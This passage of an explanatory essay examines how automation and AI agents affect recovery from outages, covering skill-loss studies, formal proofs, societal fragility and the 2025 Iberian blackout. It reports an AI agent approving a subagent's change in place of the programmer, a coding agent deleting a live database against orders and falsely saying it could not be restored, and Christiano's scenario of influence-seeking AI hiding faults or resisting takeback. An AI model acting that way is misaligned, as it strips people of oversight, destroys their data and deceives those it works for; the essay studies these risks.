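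## Does AI make recovery harder or easier?

The automation in most of those incident records follows rules that engineers wrote. An engineer can find out why AWS's Enactor deleted a plan by reading its code and finding the line responsible. Companies now also give this kind of work to AI agents, in which a language model decides what to do next and then does it, for example by editing a program or restarting a server. The model's decision comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training rather than from a line of code, and researchers can trace only fragments of how those numbers produce an answer.

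Rushby could search the MD-88's autopilot for surprises because it followed rules he could examine. In the talk *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, Reed, an incident manager at the financial company Chime, says that AI may not respond the same way twice. An engineer may therefore be unable to reproduce its mistake. However, agents usually keep a log of their commands, a record that the crew of the China Airlines 747 did not get from their autopilot.

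Agents can also change a running system faster than people can follow. In one of Reed's examples, a programmer asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to add some translated text to a program, but to confirm the wording with them first. Claude passed the job to a second agent and then approved that agent's work in the programmer's place, so the programmer never got a chance to stop the change.

Even an agent that only writes code, and doesn't operate the running system, may leave what Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, calls a hole in our understanding of the program. Engineers have always had to maintain code by colleagues who had left, but those colleagues once understood it, while perhaps nobody has ever understood a program that an agent wrote. An engineer can ask an AI to explain the code, and that may work better than contacting a former colleague.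 More and more software is in this position. Anthropic found that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had more than doubled since late 2025.

### What programmers learn when AI writes the code

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people who use AI to write code understand that code less well. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution, and the other half worked without it. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

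The blog post *AI Coding Assistants May Hinder Skill Development* (2026) reports that participants who had used AI scored about 50% on average, against 67% for the rest. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but it is large either way. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, meaning finding and diagnosing errors, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. They think the group without AI learned more about debugging because it ran into more errors and had to fix them. Bainbridge had made much the same argument about plant operators.

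The AI did not save a significant amount of time on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. Results varied widely with how people used it.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
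| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The people who relied on the AI for debugging were the slowest and learned the least. But the groups were tiny, and because people chose their own approach, those who struggled most may simply have asked for the most help.

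Other trials suggest that how people use AI does matter. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews one by Contractor and Reyes, in which 211 people took tests under supervision. Access to an AI assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were largest among people who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant generate text lost their gains when they no longer had the assistant. In another set of trials with 1,222 participants, unaided performance fell by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

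Shen and Tamkin's quiz came straight after the tasks, so it measured whether people had acquired a skill, not whether they later lost it. This makes it a better test of Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of operators than of her claim that skills fade. The Polish colonoscopy study, with its very experienced doctors, is a closer test of that claim. The assistant in Shen and Tamkin's study was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Today's agents can write a whole program without the user asking any questions, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from using them. But these agents are also much better at fixing errors, and an engineer in a real outage can usually ask one for help, so the quiz scores matter most when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

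In *AI and the ironies of automation*, Friedrichsen argues that the damage is not visible yet because the people who supervise AI agents learned their trade by doing the work themselves. He expects a new job of "AI fixer" for people who stay in practice by doing by hand what agents normally do. That is plausible, but someone would have to pay them to do routine work more slowly than the agents could.

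### An incident that grew

According to the published summary of Reed's talk, over-reliance on AI "can double recovery times". The figure seems to come from a single incident, one of the examples Reed collected from other engineers. A company ran two versions of the same service, written in the programming languages Java and Go. The Go version failed to label some data, so the engineers asked an AI to translate the relevant Java code into Go.

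The engineers were using AI because they didn't know Go, but not knowing Go also made it hard for them to check the result, and they had forgotten to ask for tests. The new code caused a second incident, and the team had to deploy the service two or three times and spend days cleaning up. Reed estimates that this made the incident two to three times as long, though he says he cannot prove it.

It is also unclear what to compare the team's use of AI with. Without AI, the same engineers would have had to learn some Go during the outage, which might have taken just as long. Reed instead compares it with getting help from a Go programmer, whom he thinks the person coordinating the response would have found if the team had mentioned that it was using AI. So the AI may have done harm mainly by hiding that the team lacked the expertise it needed, much as the autopilot had hidden the commuter captain's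 trouble with instrument approaches.

Companies have responded differently to reports that AI coding tools caused outages. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent also told him that he could not restore the data, but he was able to. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had deleted and rebuilt part of an AWS service, interrupting the service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and said that the same thing could have happened with any tool, or by hand.

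Amazon's reply explains how to prevent a repeat, but it does not settle whether AI made the mistake more likely, since an engineer with the same access would probably have hesitated before deleting everything. Lemkin's case is more informative about recovery, because the agent's false statement could have stopped him from trying the repair that worked.

Wrong advice from AI can hurt people's performance more than right advice helps it. Reed describes a 2025 study, co-written by David Woods, in which nurses performed 53% to 67% better with AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. If every case were at one of these extremes, the AI would need to be right about 64% of the time to do more good than harm, based on the midpoint of each range. An AI that is right 95% of the time would easily exceed that threshold. But if a company lets AI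 repair whatever it can, people handle only the other 5% of cases, and the AI's diagnosis of those may well be wrong.

### Nine agents and no one in charge

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single AI agent and to a team of nine agents, made up of a manager and eight programmers who were each responsible for one part. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between missed cases and higher costs.

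With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. The teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix the problem if they did notice. These three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. Each programmer in the team mostly kept to its own part, so a fault in the program as a whole could be no one's responsibility.

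On another job, a program that recommends news articles, Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. The three behaviours explained less of the difference on this job. A company therefore can't assume that a better model will make a better team, or that a team that does well on one job will do well on another.

Neither job involved repairing a failed system, but the experiment is relevant to recovery because a team that never runs the whole program can easily leave hidden defects in it, which engineers may have to find years later. Group chats and reviews by other agents did not reliably help. The best results came from making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any part of it, and having the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

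Teams of agents can also lose their shared understanding of a job, as Microsoft's engineers did in their 11 chats. When Anthropic had agents write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents at first lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a shared record of which statements they still had to prove.

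### Finding the fault

AI has become much better at diagnosis in about a year. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test with 21 real logic bugs, which let a program run normally but make it break a rule it should follow. The models saw the faulty source code but not the fix. To succeed, they had to supply an input that made the faulty and corrected programs give different results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, found one by reviewing the code. Opus 4.5 found five, Mythos 5 found 11, and Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, found 15.

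Some of this success may come from memory, because the newer models recognised most of the bugs that had become public by the end of 2024. Nine of the 21 bugs were not recognised by any model, and Mythos 5.2 found five of those, compared with ten of the other 12. Five out of nine is still a strong result, since the programs' own developers had missed these bugs.

When the researchers told Mythos 5 which rule each program had broken, it found 20 of the 21 bugs instead of 11. Much of the difficulty was therefore in working out what each program was supposed to do. The people who run a system may know rules they have never written down, such as that a refund must never exceed the original payment. If they forget those rules, the AI will probably be worse at diagnosing failures.

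AI can also search for the interactions that make complex systems hard to diagnose. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that Claude listed more than 17,000 settings in 25 widely used programs. A program with the average number of settings, 680, has over 230,000 possible pairs, far more than anyone would check by hand. Claude found 162 combinations whose effect the documentation didn't explain. In one program, a setting that should only have delayed an identity check switched it off, and nobody had noticed for 21 years. Engineers who learn about such a conflict beforehand don't have to discover it during an outage.

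But people still have to make and distribute many of the repairs. By May 2026, Anthropic and its partners had used AI to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, faster than the volunteers and companies that maintain the software could fix them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026).

Finding a bug in source code is also easier in one respect than diagnosing a live outage, because the code doesn't change during the search. The cloud network described earlier, in which agents resolved more than 90% of well-understood failures, is better evidence about running systems, but not about unfamiliar failures. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) covers a wider range of failures, drawn from 911 published incidents at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services, GitHub and the software company Atlassian. Models read the title, a summary and the impact of each incident, and have to name the cause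 and the remedy. This is easier than diagnosing a live outage in that somebody has already sorted the important facts from the noise, which Microsoft's engineers could not do in November. It is harder in that the models cannot run a command to test a guess, as an engineer or an agent could.

The Korea Times reports that Microsoft plans to have AI agents help its engineers interpret diagnostic data and wants to resolve future incidents worldwide within an hour. Agents might have shortened the diagnosis in November, but they would have helped less with the slow work of repairing the servers. According to another memo, an urgent fix in a separate incident took five to six days to reach all of Microsoft's systems, so recovery would have taken most of a week even if an agent had diagnosed the fault immediately.

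### Proofs in place of understanding

Perhaps engineers don't need to understand AI-written code if they can be certain it works. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Nonsense in the AI's proof doesn't matter, because a small, separate program checks every step and rejects invalid proofs.

Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Claude started from the libraries' fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any make it crash. A fuzz test can try a billion inputs and still miss one that causes a crash. Claude turned each test into a mathematical statement, roughly "no input below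 this size makes the program crash", and wrote a proof, which a program called Rocq checked.

The proofs cover 239 of these tests and run to about 180 million lines, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*. In the process, Claude found bugs that years of testing had not caught, fixed them and proved the corrected versions. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of nearly 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. This is a latent defect, like the one Microsoft's load tests missed.

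A proof can help with recovery by narrowing where engineers need to look. If a service crashes while unpacking files, and a proof rules out a crash in the unpacking library, they can start with the rest of the system. This works only if they know exactly what the proof covers. The proofs described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) cover single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, and inputs under 64 megabytes. They apply to a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system.

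Proofs of this kind would not have prevented the AWS and Microsoft outages, whose bugs appeared only when several tasks ran at once. Other formal methods can handle such bugs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how an Anthropic engineer had Claude write a formal model of one of the company's programs. This led to 16 corrections, some for race conditions like the one at AWS.

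Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, welcome this as a way to find bugs but say it doesn't show that the code is correct. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, the formal statement of what it should do, and somebody has to get that statement right. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run another verification company, warn in Inc. Russia that people may feel falsely secure if AI also writes the specification. If an AI misunderstands how refunds work, it can write faulty refund code, a specification with the same mistake and a valid proof that the two match.

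A proof also assumes that whatever the program runs on works correctly. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer tested a proven file-compression program and found a memory error in the software underneath it. An engineer who thought the proof covered that software too might have checked it last.

### If AI does the recovering

One could accept all the evidence about lost skills and still think it will soon be irrelevant. Hardly any programmers can read the machine code their tools produce, but this doesn't prevent services from being restored after a failure. If AI diagnoses and repairs failures better than people do, human understanding of the systems may matter very little.

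A hypothetical example shows how favorable this trade-off can be. Suppose six engineers take turns on call for a service with 120 incidents a year, and each incident takes them an hour to resolve. An AI agent then starts resolving 118 of the 120 in five minutes each, which cuts the total time for those incidents from 118 hours a year to about 10. Even if the engineers become badly out of practice, the two remaining incidents would each have to last more than 55 hours before the yearly total was higher than it was without the agent.

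Those two incidents would be hard to resolve, however. Each engineer, who used to handle 20 incidents a year, would now handle one every three years. By the time an incident reached an engineer, the agent would have failed to fix it and might have changed several things in the attempt, so the engineer would have to work out what the agent did as well as what was wrong originally. Better agents will leave fewer such cases. But if the law of stretched systems holds, companies will also use better agents to run systems that are harder to repair.

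An AI that repairs a service may also fail along with it. Microsoft's November outage disrupted its AI assistant, Copilot, as well as email. An agent needs computing power, a network connection, a login and access to the system's logs, and a large outage can take away any of these. When Facebook's engineers lost their network, they could travel to the data centres, but an agent that runs in the same data centres as the service, or logs in through the same system, stops working when they fail. The people who then take over will have handled one incident in three years.

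A company could have a second AI check the first, but this adds little if both make the same mistakes. Suppose each model misdiagnoses 5% of incidents. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in 0.25% of incidents. If the second model is also wrong in 60% of the incidents the first gets wrong, both will be wrong in 3%. Models trained on similar data may well share mistakes.

In the experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, peer review evidently failed because of how the work was divided. All the agents in a team used the same model, so they could have had the same blind spots, but when it worked alone, that model detected that the sepsis program would harm patients. A company that only replaced the reviewers with a different model might therefore not fix the problem.

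Mathematicians already rely on a checker that works nothing like a language model. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, in about 17 million lines of code, more than any person could read through. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why mathematicians can still trust the proof. The proof checker, Lean, applies fixed logical rules, and programmers have written its core in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others. People don't need to follow the proof as long as they understand the statement it proves and have good reason to trust the checker.

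Some repairs come close to this. If an agent restarts a web service, anyone can see whether the pages load again, just as a trader could see Knight Capital losing money without following the trades. If the restart doesn't help, little is lost. Nobody needs to understand why the agent chose that server, provided that it runs on separate equipment and people can still restart the service without it. Having an agent repair a damaged database of patients' prescriptions is different. The records may look complete the next morning, but the hospital may discover wrong doses in a few hundred of them only months later, after it has overwritten its last good backup. Somebody then has to work out which records the agent changed and what they contained before.

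## Could a whole society lose the ability to recover?

A hospital that loses its prescription records can ask pharmacies and family doctors for copies. Engineers repairing a large outage usually have outside help too. During Facebook's outage, staff could drive to the data centres because the roads and petrol stations still worked. If the systems that provide such help failed at the same time, recovery could take far longer, and some writers fear it might never happen.

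### The fragile world hypothesis

In 2020 Manheim proposed the "fragile world hypothesis", which holds that if technological development continues indefinitely, civilisation will become more and more fragile until a shock large enough to make it collapse is nearly certain. The hypothesis builds on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. One ball might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Manheim argued that civilisation can collapse even without a black ball, because harmless inventions come to depend on one another.

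He uses farming as an example. A family farm once needed a family to run it, a blacksmith to make ploughs and horseshoes, and animals to pull the ploughs. If it lost one of these, it could often borrow from neighbours, because they were unlikely to have the same trouble at the same time. A modern farm needs satellite positioning, specialised computer chips, the factories that make them, and distant servers that analyse its data. If the servers go down, a farmer may not know how much to water the maize. A dairy farm that has given up paper records may not know how much feed it has.

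Manheim's basic model is a system that needs every one of its parts. If part *i* has a probability *Fᵢ* of failing in a given year, independently of the others, then

*chance that the system fails = 1 − ∏(1 − Fᵢ)*

Each term in brackets is the chance that one part keeps working, and ∏ means multiplying these terms together. The table applies the formula to invented farms. Each supplier and each shared factory has a 1% chance of failing in a year, unless the table gives a lower figure.

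| Farm | Chance of a stoppage in a year |
|---|---|
| 3 inputs, one supplier each | 3.0% |
| 30 inputs, one supplier each | 26.0% |
| 30 inputs, one supplier each, ten times as reliable | 3.0% |
| 30 inputs, two independent suppliers each | 0.3% |
| 30 inputs, two suppliers each, but 4 pairs of suppliers depend on a shared factory | 4.2% |

A farm that needs thirty inputs instead of three is nearly nine times as likely to face a stoppage. More reliable suppliers can cancel that increase, and a second supplier for each input reduces the risk further. But if those suppliers all depend on four shared factories, a stoppage then becomes 14 times as likely, and the farmer may not know that the factories exist.

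Carmakers made a discovery of this kind in 2011, when the Japanese tsunami shut a pigment factory. They had tried to reduce the risks in their supply chains, but all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from that factory. Manheim also cites research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing, in which 12% to 13% of firms' direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers further back in the chain. However, such figures don't show how much a shared supplier matters, since a car without metallic paint, for example, runs just as well.

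The formula describes one farm, but a country can feed itself even if many farms stop at different times. Manheim accepts that collapse requires failures to happen together or to set one another off. Collapse also requires that people cannot go back to simpler methods, and going back becomes harder as owners scrap old equipment and techniques disappear with the workers who knew them. He suspects that people may discover a dangerous fault only four or five steps after the last safe version, when returning to that version is no longer practical. The problem is worse when failures are rare, because people build more on top of a system before it first fails, much as demand grows on a power grid that has had no small blackouts.

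Firms also have too little reason to prevent such failures. If a firm's collapse would cost its owners €10 million and everyone else €90 million, the owners will spend on safety as if only €10 million were at stake. Manheim therefore treats resilience as a public good, like clean air, that markets provide too little of.

He says that the hypothesis fails if any one of three assumptions is false:

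- In at least one critical system, such as food, communication or transport, new technology keeps favouring efficiency over resilience.
- Resources never become so abundant that robustness is easy to afford.
- Fragility stays hard enough to find that some failures take people by surprise.

The airlines' safety record doesn't refute the hypothesis, because efficiency has to take priority in only one critical system. Abundance may not help much if people always use up spare capacity, as the law of stretched systems predicts. The assumption about hidden fragility looks the weakest, since AI has already found a conflict between settings that nobody had noticed for 21 years. But people are also using AI to build new systems, which may contain new conflicts.

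"Nearly certain" is also a weaker claim than it sounds. A civilisation with a constant 0.1% chance of collapse each year has a 63% chance of collapsing within 1,000 years and a more than 99.99% chance within 10,000, even if it never becomes more fragile. Deciding what to do now requires knowing how high the yearly chance is and how fast it is rising. Manheim estimates neither, but writes that the risk in modern farming is probably not yet critical.

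### When automated systems fail together

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a related danger in *What failure looks like* (2019). He imagines AI gradually taking over much of the work of companies, police forces and armies. Systems sometimes fail badly, but people may handle small failures so well that they never get a medium-sized warning. Eventually they "could not recover from a correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail at once.

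Christiano expects such a failure to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The shock puts a few automated systems into conditions unlike those they were trained on, and they start to behave badly. This causes other systems to fail, and frightened people make further mistakes. By then, people can no longer do the failed machines' work themselves.

Christiano combined this with a separate claim that some AI systems will seek influence for themselves. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that wanted influence would perform well to get it. It would have reason to behave while people could recover from its misbehaviour, and much less reason once they could not. Christiano thought it very plausible that training would produce such systems by default, but he did not know how often. One objection is that the most influential systems would have the most to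 lose from a catastrophe, so they might try to prevent one. They might still risk one if they expected people to take their influence away.

A disaster can happen when many organisations depend on the same AI model and it fails for all of them at once, even if the model has no goals of its own. Suppose most of a country's supermarkets order food through one model, and it sends lorries to the wrong towns after a flood unlike any in its training data. The model doesn't resist when engineers switch it off, but the shops can't recover until their staff can order by phone, which may take days if nobody remembers whom to call.

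If the model also sought influence, it might hide the fault or interfere with the engineers. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano named two obstacles to taking work back from a vast number of AI workers: people would have no other options, and the AI workers could stop them. Research on automation and recovery is relevant to the first obstacle but provides very little evidence about whether AI systems would fight back. Christiano regards the powerful systems that remain afterwards as the key difference between his scenario and an ordinary accident.

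### Answers nobody can explain

Dependence can also grow because people stop needing explanations. In 2019 the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain used the term "intellectual debt" for the missing understanding when people use an answer that works but don't know why. Doctors recommended aspirin for decades before researchers could explain how it relieves pain. Zittrain worried that machine learning would create such debts faster than people could find the explanations, and that the debts would add up as one system's answers became another's data.

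He recalled two booksellers on Amazon whose pricing programs each set a price based on the other's, until a used biology book cost more than a million dollars. Each program followed a simple rule, so the example is better evidence that systems can interact badly than that they can give answers nobody can explain. The error was also easy to fix, because a person could see at once that the price was absurd.

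Intellectual debt makes recovery harder mainly when conditions change. A waterworks might use an AI model that sets the chlorine dose more accurately than the chemists' old formula did. If the model is unavailable for a day, the staff can repeat yesterday's dose. If the river floods on the same day, that dose may be wrong, and the staff need to know what it depended on. Chemists who still have the old formula can make the water safe, perhaps at a higher cost. The debt becomes dangerous once the older method has also been lost.

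### Restarting Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 p.m., leaving more than 50 million people without electricity. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the blackout was Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

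In the half hour before the collapse, power on the grid twice began to swing back and forth. Operators calmed the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised the voltage. As *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) points out, steps that damp such swings can leave less room for controlling voltage. The voltage then climbed quickly, and protective devices disconnected generators that had been helping to hold it down. The voltage rose further, and more generators disconnected. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the grid lost more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation in about 78 seconds. Automatic systems cut off customers as designed, but they were designed mainly for power shortages and could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage.

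More automation might have helped. Operators had to connect shunt reactors, devices that lower the voltage, by hand. About 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and the operators had no time to connect the rest. The protective devices spread the failure, but they probably also prevented equipment damage that would have taken much longer to repair.

A dead grid is hard to restart because most power stations need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls. Operators can bring in power from a neighbouring grid that still works, or use a "black-start" station, such as a hydroelectric plant that can start without outside power. This station powers a few lines so that other stations can start. Supply has to match demand at all times, so operators reconnect customers in small blocks. This creates an island of working grid, which they enlarge and then synchronise with others.

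In Spain and Portugal, operators used both methods. Power Peak Digest reports that Spain had eight black-start islands running by 3:30 p.m.

| Time since the collapse | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 min | The first high-voltage line from France is live again |
| 31 min | The connection with Morocco is live again |
| About 3 h | Eight black-start islands are running in Spain |
| 3 h 38 min | The first black-start station starts in Portugal |
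| 6 h 3 min | Portugal is connected to Spain again |
| 11 h 49 min | Operators have restored Portugal's transmission grid |
| 15 h 27 min | Operators have restored Spain's transmission grid |

Some customers waited a little longer than the table suggests, because homes can still be without power after the transmission grid is live again. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) puts the last reconnections at around 17 hours. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, reported that it was meeting 99.95% of demand by 7 a.m., more than 18 hours after the collapse.

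heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* describes the speed of the recovery as a masterstroke for an outage of this size. But several attempts to build islands failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Some black-start stations had trouble starting. Solar and wind generators that operators could not control upset the balance in small islands. The transmission operators' phones kept working, but voice communications failed at local distribution companies and power stations, which the operators needed to coordinate with.

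The blackout may have caused at least eight deaths. The dead included a Portuguese woman whose home ventilator ran out of battery and three members of a Spanish family who probably died from generator fumes.

### From a power grid to a society

Countries have restarted dead grids many times. Italy's blackout in 2003 affected about 56 million people and lasted around 12 hours. After Pakistan's blackout in 2023, most regions got power back in 12 or 13 hours, although some rural areas waited up to three days. Keith Bell, quoted by UKERC, counts one or two major power failures a year worldwide. These recoveries are strong evidence that a society can lose a critical system for most of a day and get it back.

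The Iberian recovery also relied on a grid that had not failed. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* confirms that the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance, so France could supply power almost immediately. If France had lost power too, Spain would have depended much more on black starts, and several regions had failed to build islands that way. They might have succeeded at a second attempt, and Portugal started two stations of its own before power arrived from Spain. Spain might therefore have recovered alone, but it would probably have taken longer.

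A longer recovery can outlast the backups it depends on, and each backup that runs out delays the recovery further, which gives the others more time to run out. Suppose that with working phones and help from a neighbouring grid, engineers can restart a region's power grid in 10 hours, and the phone network's batteries last 12 hours. Without the neighbour's help, the same work takes 14 hours, so the batteries run out with two hours of work left. That work takes three times as long without phones, so the restart takes 18 hours in all. By then a water company's generators may be out of fuel, and a power station that needs the water can't start.

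Power Magazine reports that the panel wants grid operators and important power stations to have at least 24 hours of communications that don't depend on public networks. That would have covered the whole Iberian restart, which took about 15 and a half hours.

The phones and the power grid depended on each other, but some other systems have kept their fallbacks. Spanish and Portuguese hospitals switched to generators, and some British health staff went back to paper during the Microsoft 365 outage. Manheim's example of farms without paper records is a reasonable warning about what could disappear, but he describes what might happen to such farms rather than an actual case.

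Manheim concedes that computer networks are not fragile in the way he fears, because engineers designed them to survive broken parts. But he adds that the engineers prepared for the faults they expected, and that companies economise on backups. He says this leaves networks exposed to other faults, much as firebreaks leave a forest exposed to unusual sparks. The AWS and Microsoft outages fit this description. Yet both companies restored most of their services within about a day, so the unexpected faults delayed recovery but did not prevent it.

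Switching to another supplier may not help if the alternatives share a weakness. In nature, several species can often fill the same role, whereas the backup for a computer program is frequently a copy with the same bugs. The Spectre security flaws affected processors from rival manufacturers because the processors all used the same technique to run programs faster. If electricity, phone and fuel companies all came to rely on a few similar AI models, one flaw could affect all three. How likely this is depends on how many of the companies would use the same models and how many would still have people who could manage without them.

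Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* that early work on catastrophes concentrated on hazards, such as asteroids, and neglected how the interconnected world would respond to one. They review a theory of "synchronous failure", in which global crises result from the growing scale of human activity, tighter connections and declining diversity. Manheim worries about the same trends. Arnscheidt and colleagues offer a framework for thinking about such risks. They say it is not a complete causal model, and a government could not use it to work out how close its own country is to collapse.

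As a rough guide, they define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 10% of humanity. The Iberian blackout may have killed about one person in seven million, so a catastrophe on that scale would be roughly 700,000 times as deadly per person. Blackouts and cloud outages are good evidence about how systems stop and how they depend on one another during a restart. To conclude from them that a society might never recover, one has to assume that several critical systems fail together, that their backups run out before anyone can restart them, and that nobody outside can help. None of the outages described here met all three conditions.

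## What makes automated systems easier to recover from?

Spain restarted its grid within a day partly because some of its power stations could start without outside electricity, an ability their owners had paid for long before anyone needed it. Most remedies for slow recovery likewise cost money every year but help on only a few days. Different obstacles also need different remedies, such as a better display for a pilot who can't tell what the autopilot is doing, or a key for an engineer who is locked out of a data centre.

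### Showing what the automation is doing

Bainbridge proposed that automation should fail obviously, watch for unusual movement in whatever it controls, and decide in steps that people can follow. Watching for unusual movement is often the easiest to add. In the leaking tank example, an alarm on the valve would have sounded after two hours instead of thirteen. It needs no new sensor if the controller already tracks the valve's position. But the valve also opens wider when the pumps draw more water, so a simple alarm would go off on busy days when nothing was leaking. To prevent these false alarms, engineers would have to compare the valve's position with the position expected at current demand, and update the comparison whenever they changed the pumps.

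A large plant needs many such alarms. Bainbridge wanted "alarms on alarms" where necessary, but she warned that a mass of flashing red lights confuses people. She therefore preferred to add an analysis of the alarms, which might show, for example, that one failed pump explains twenty of them. The crew of Air France 447 could have benefited from such an analysis, since their screen listed consequences but no cause. However, a wrong analysis could push the one useful alarm to the bottom of the list. Analyzing alarms also leaves open Norman's question of how to keep people informed without irritating them.

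Computer displays can fail along with the system they describe. Bainbridge repeated a 1977 suggestion to show the main readings on directly wired instruments and use computer displays for the detail, so that operators would still have the essentials in an emergency. She also speculated that a very good display might teach operators less. Research on memory suggested that people remember information better when they have had to think about its meaning, so an operator who takes in the state of the plant at a glance may learn little about how it works.

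Decisions that people can follow may be less efficient. Suppose one heating program uses forty measurements and saves 12% of a building's fuel, while another uses three rules and saves 9%. An owner who chooses the second program gives up a further 3% saving so that a caretaker can work out why the radiators are cold. This is worthwhile only if the caretaker has to step in. In one study that Bainbridge cited, a computer aid made performance worse because operators kept making every decision themselves and then had to check the computer's too.

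She supported these proposals mainly by reasoning. Accidents like the China Airlines 747's show why people need such information, but not how much recovery time it would save.

### Practising for faults nobody has seen

Bainbridge's first suggestion for keeping up operators' skills was to let them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If the company couldn't allow that, it had to provide a simulator. A primitive simulator is enough to teach a process's basic behaviour, and simple pictures of a control panel can teach people to recognise some faults. Teaching them to recognise faults that show up only as changes over time requires a simulator that displays those changes, and training fast, accurate reactions requires an expensive, realistic one.

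In November 2022 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued guidance on flight path management that advises airlines to train pilots in hand-flying and give them opportunities to practise it. This is close to Bainbridge's first suggestion, and nearly the opposite of the policy at the airline whose Boeing 777 crashed at San Francisco. Airlines do not have to follow the guidance, and hand-flying takes up attention that a crew may need in busy airspace. If Casner's small study is right, pilots also lose navigation and diagnosis skills sooner than hand-flying skills, so they would need to practise without the map display as well as without the autopilot.

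Bainbridge concluded that training should teach general strategies instead of specific responses, because no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Trainers can still choose rare faults that trainees don't know about, so that the trainees practise working from what they can see. The best general strategies work before anyone has found the cause. For example, pilots can keep an airliner flying safely by setting a known nose angle and thrust, whichever speed probe has frozen, and operators can relieve an overloaded service by turning away some users, whatever started the overload.

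She also thought that heavily practised responses might "buy time" in failures that take longer than a few seconds to develop, provided that the training covered every category of failure. If it misses one, operators may apply the wrong response. The operators of the Marshall pipeline, for example, normally raised the pressure when there was a gap in the oil, and they did the same when the pipe had burst.

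Software engineers can regularly practise recovering from failures on the real system. Around 2010 Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off randomly chosen servers during working hours, a technique known as fault injection. If the service has a hidden defect, such as an unnoticed dependence on one server, the engineers find out while they are at work and can respond. Bainbridge had warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Fault injection mostly avoids this problem because the engineers know that faults are being injected, and because it usually breaks machines rather than giving people bad advice.

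Facebook credited such drills with helping it recover from the 2021 outage. Its engineers had practised taking a whole region offline and knew how to bring traffic back without causing new crashes. But they had never rehearsed losing the network that connects all the data centres, as happened in that outage. Companies can rehearse only the failures they have thought of and are willing to cause. A drill can also cause a real outage, as the one at Twitter nearly did.

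During AWS's October 2025 outage, one of its systems collapsed while renewing its server leases. AWS responded by building tests of how that system recovers from a failure. It already tested how its systems behaved at large scale, but recovering from a failure puts a different load on a large system than a normal busy day does.

### Cloudflare's plan to fail small

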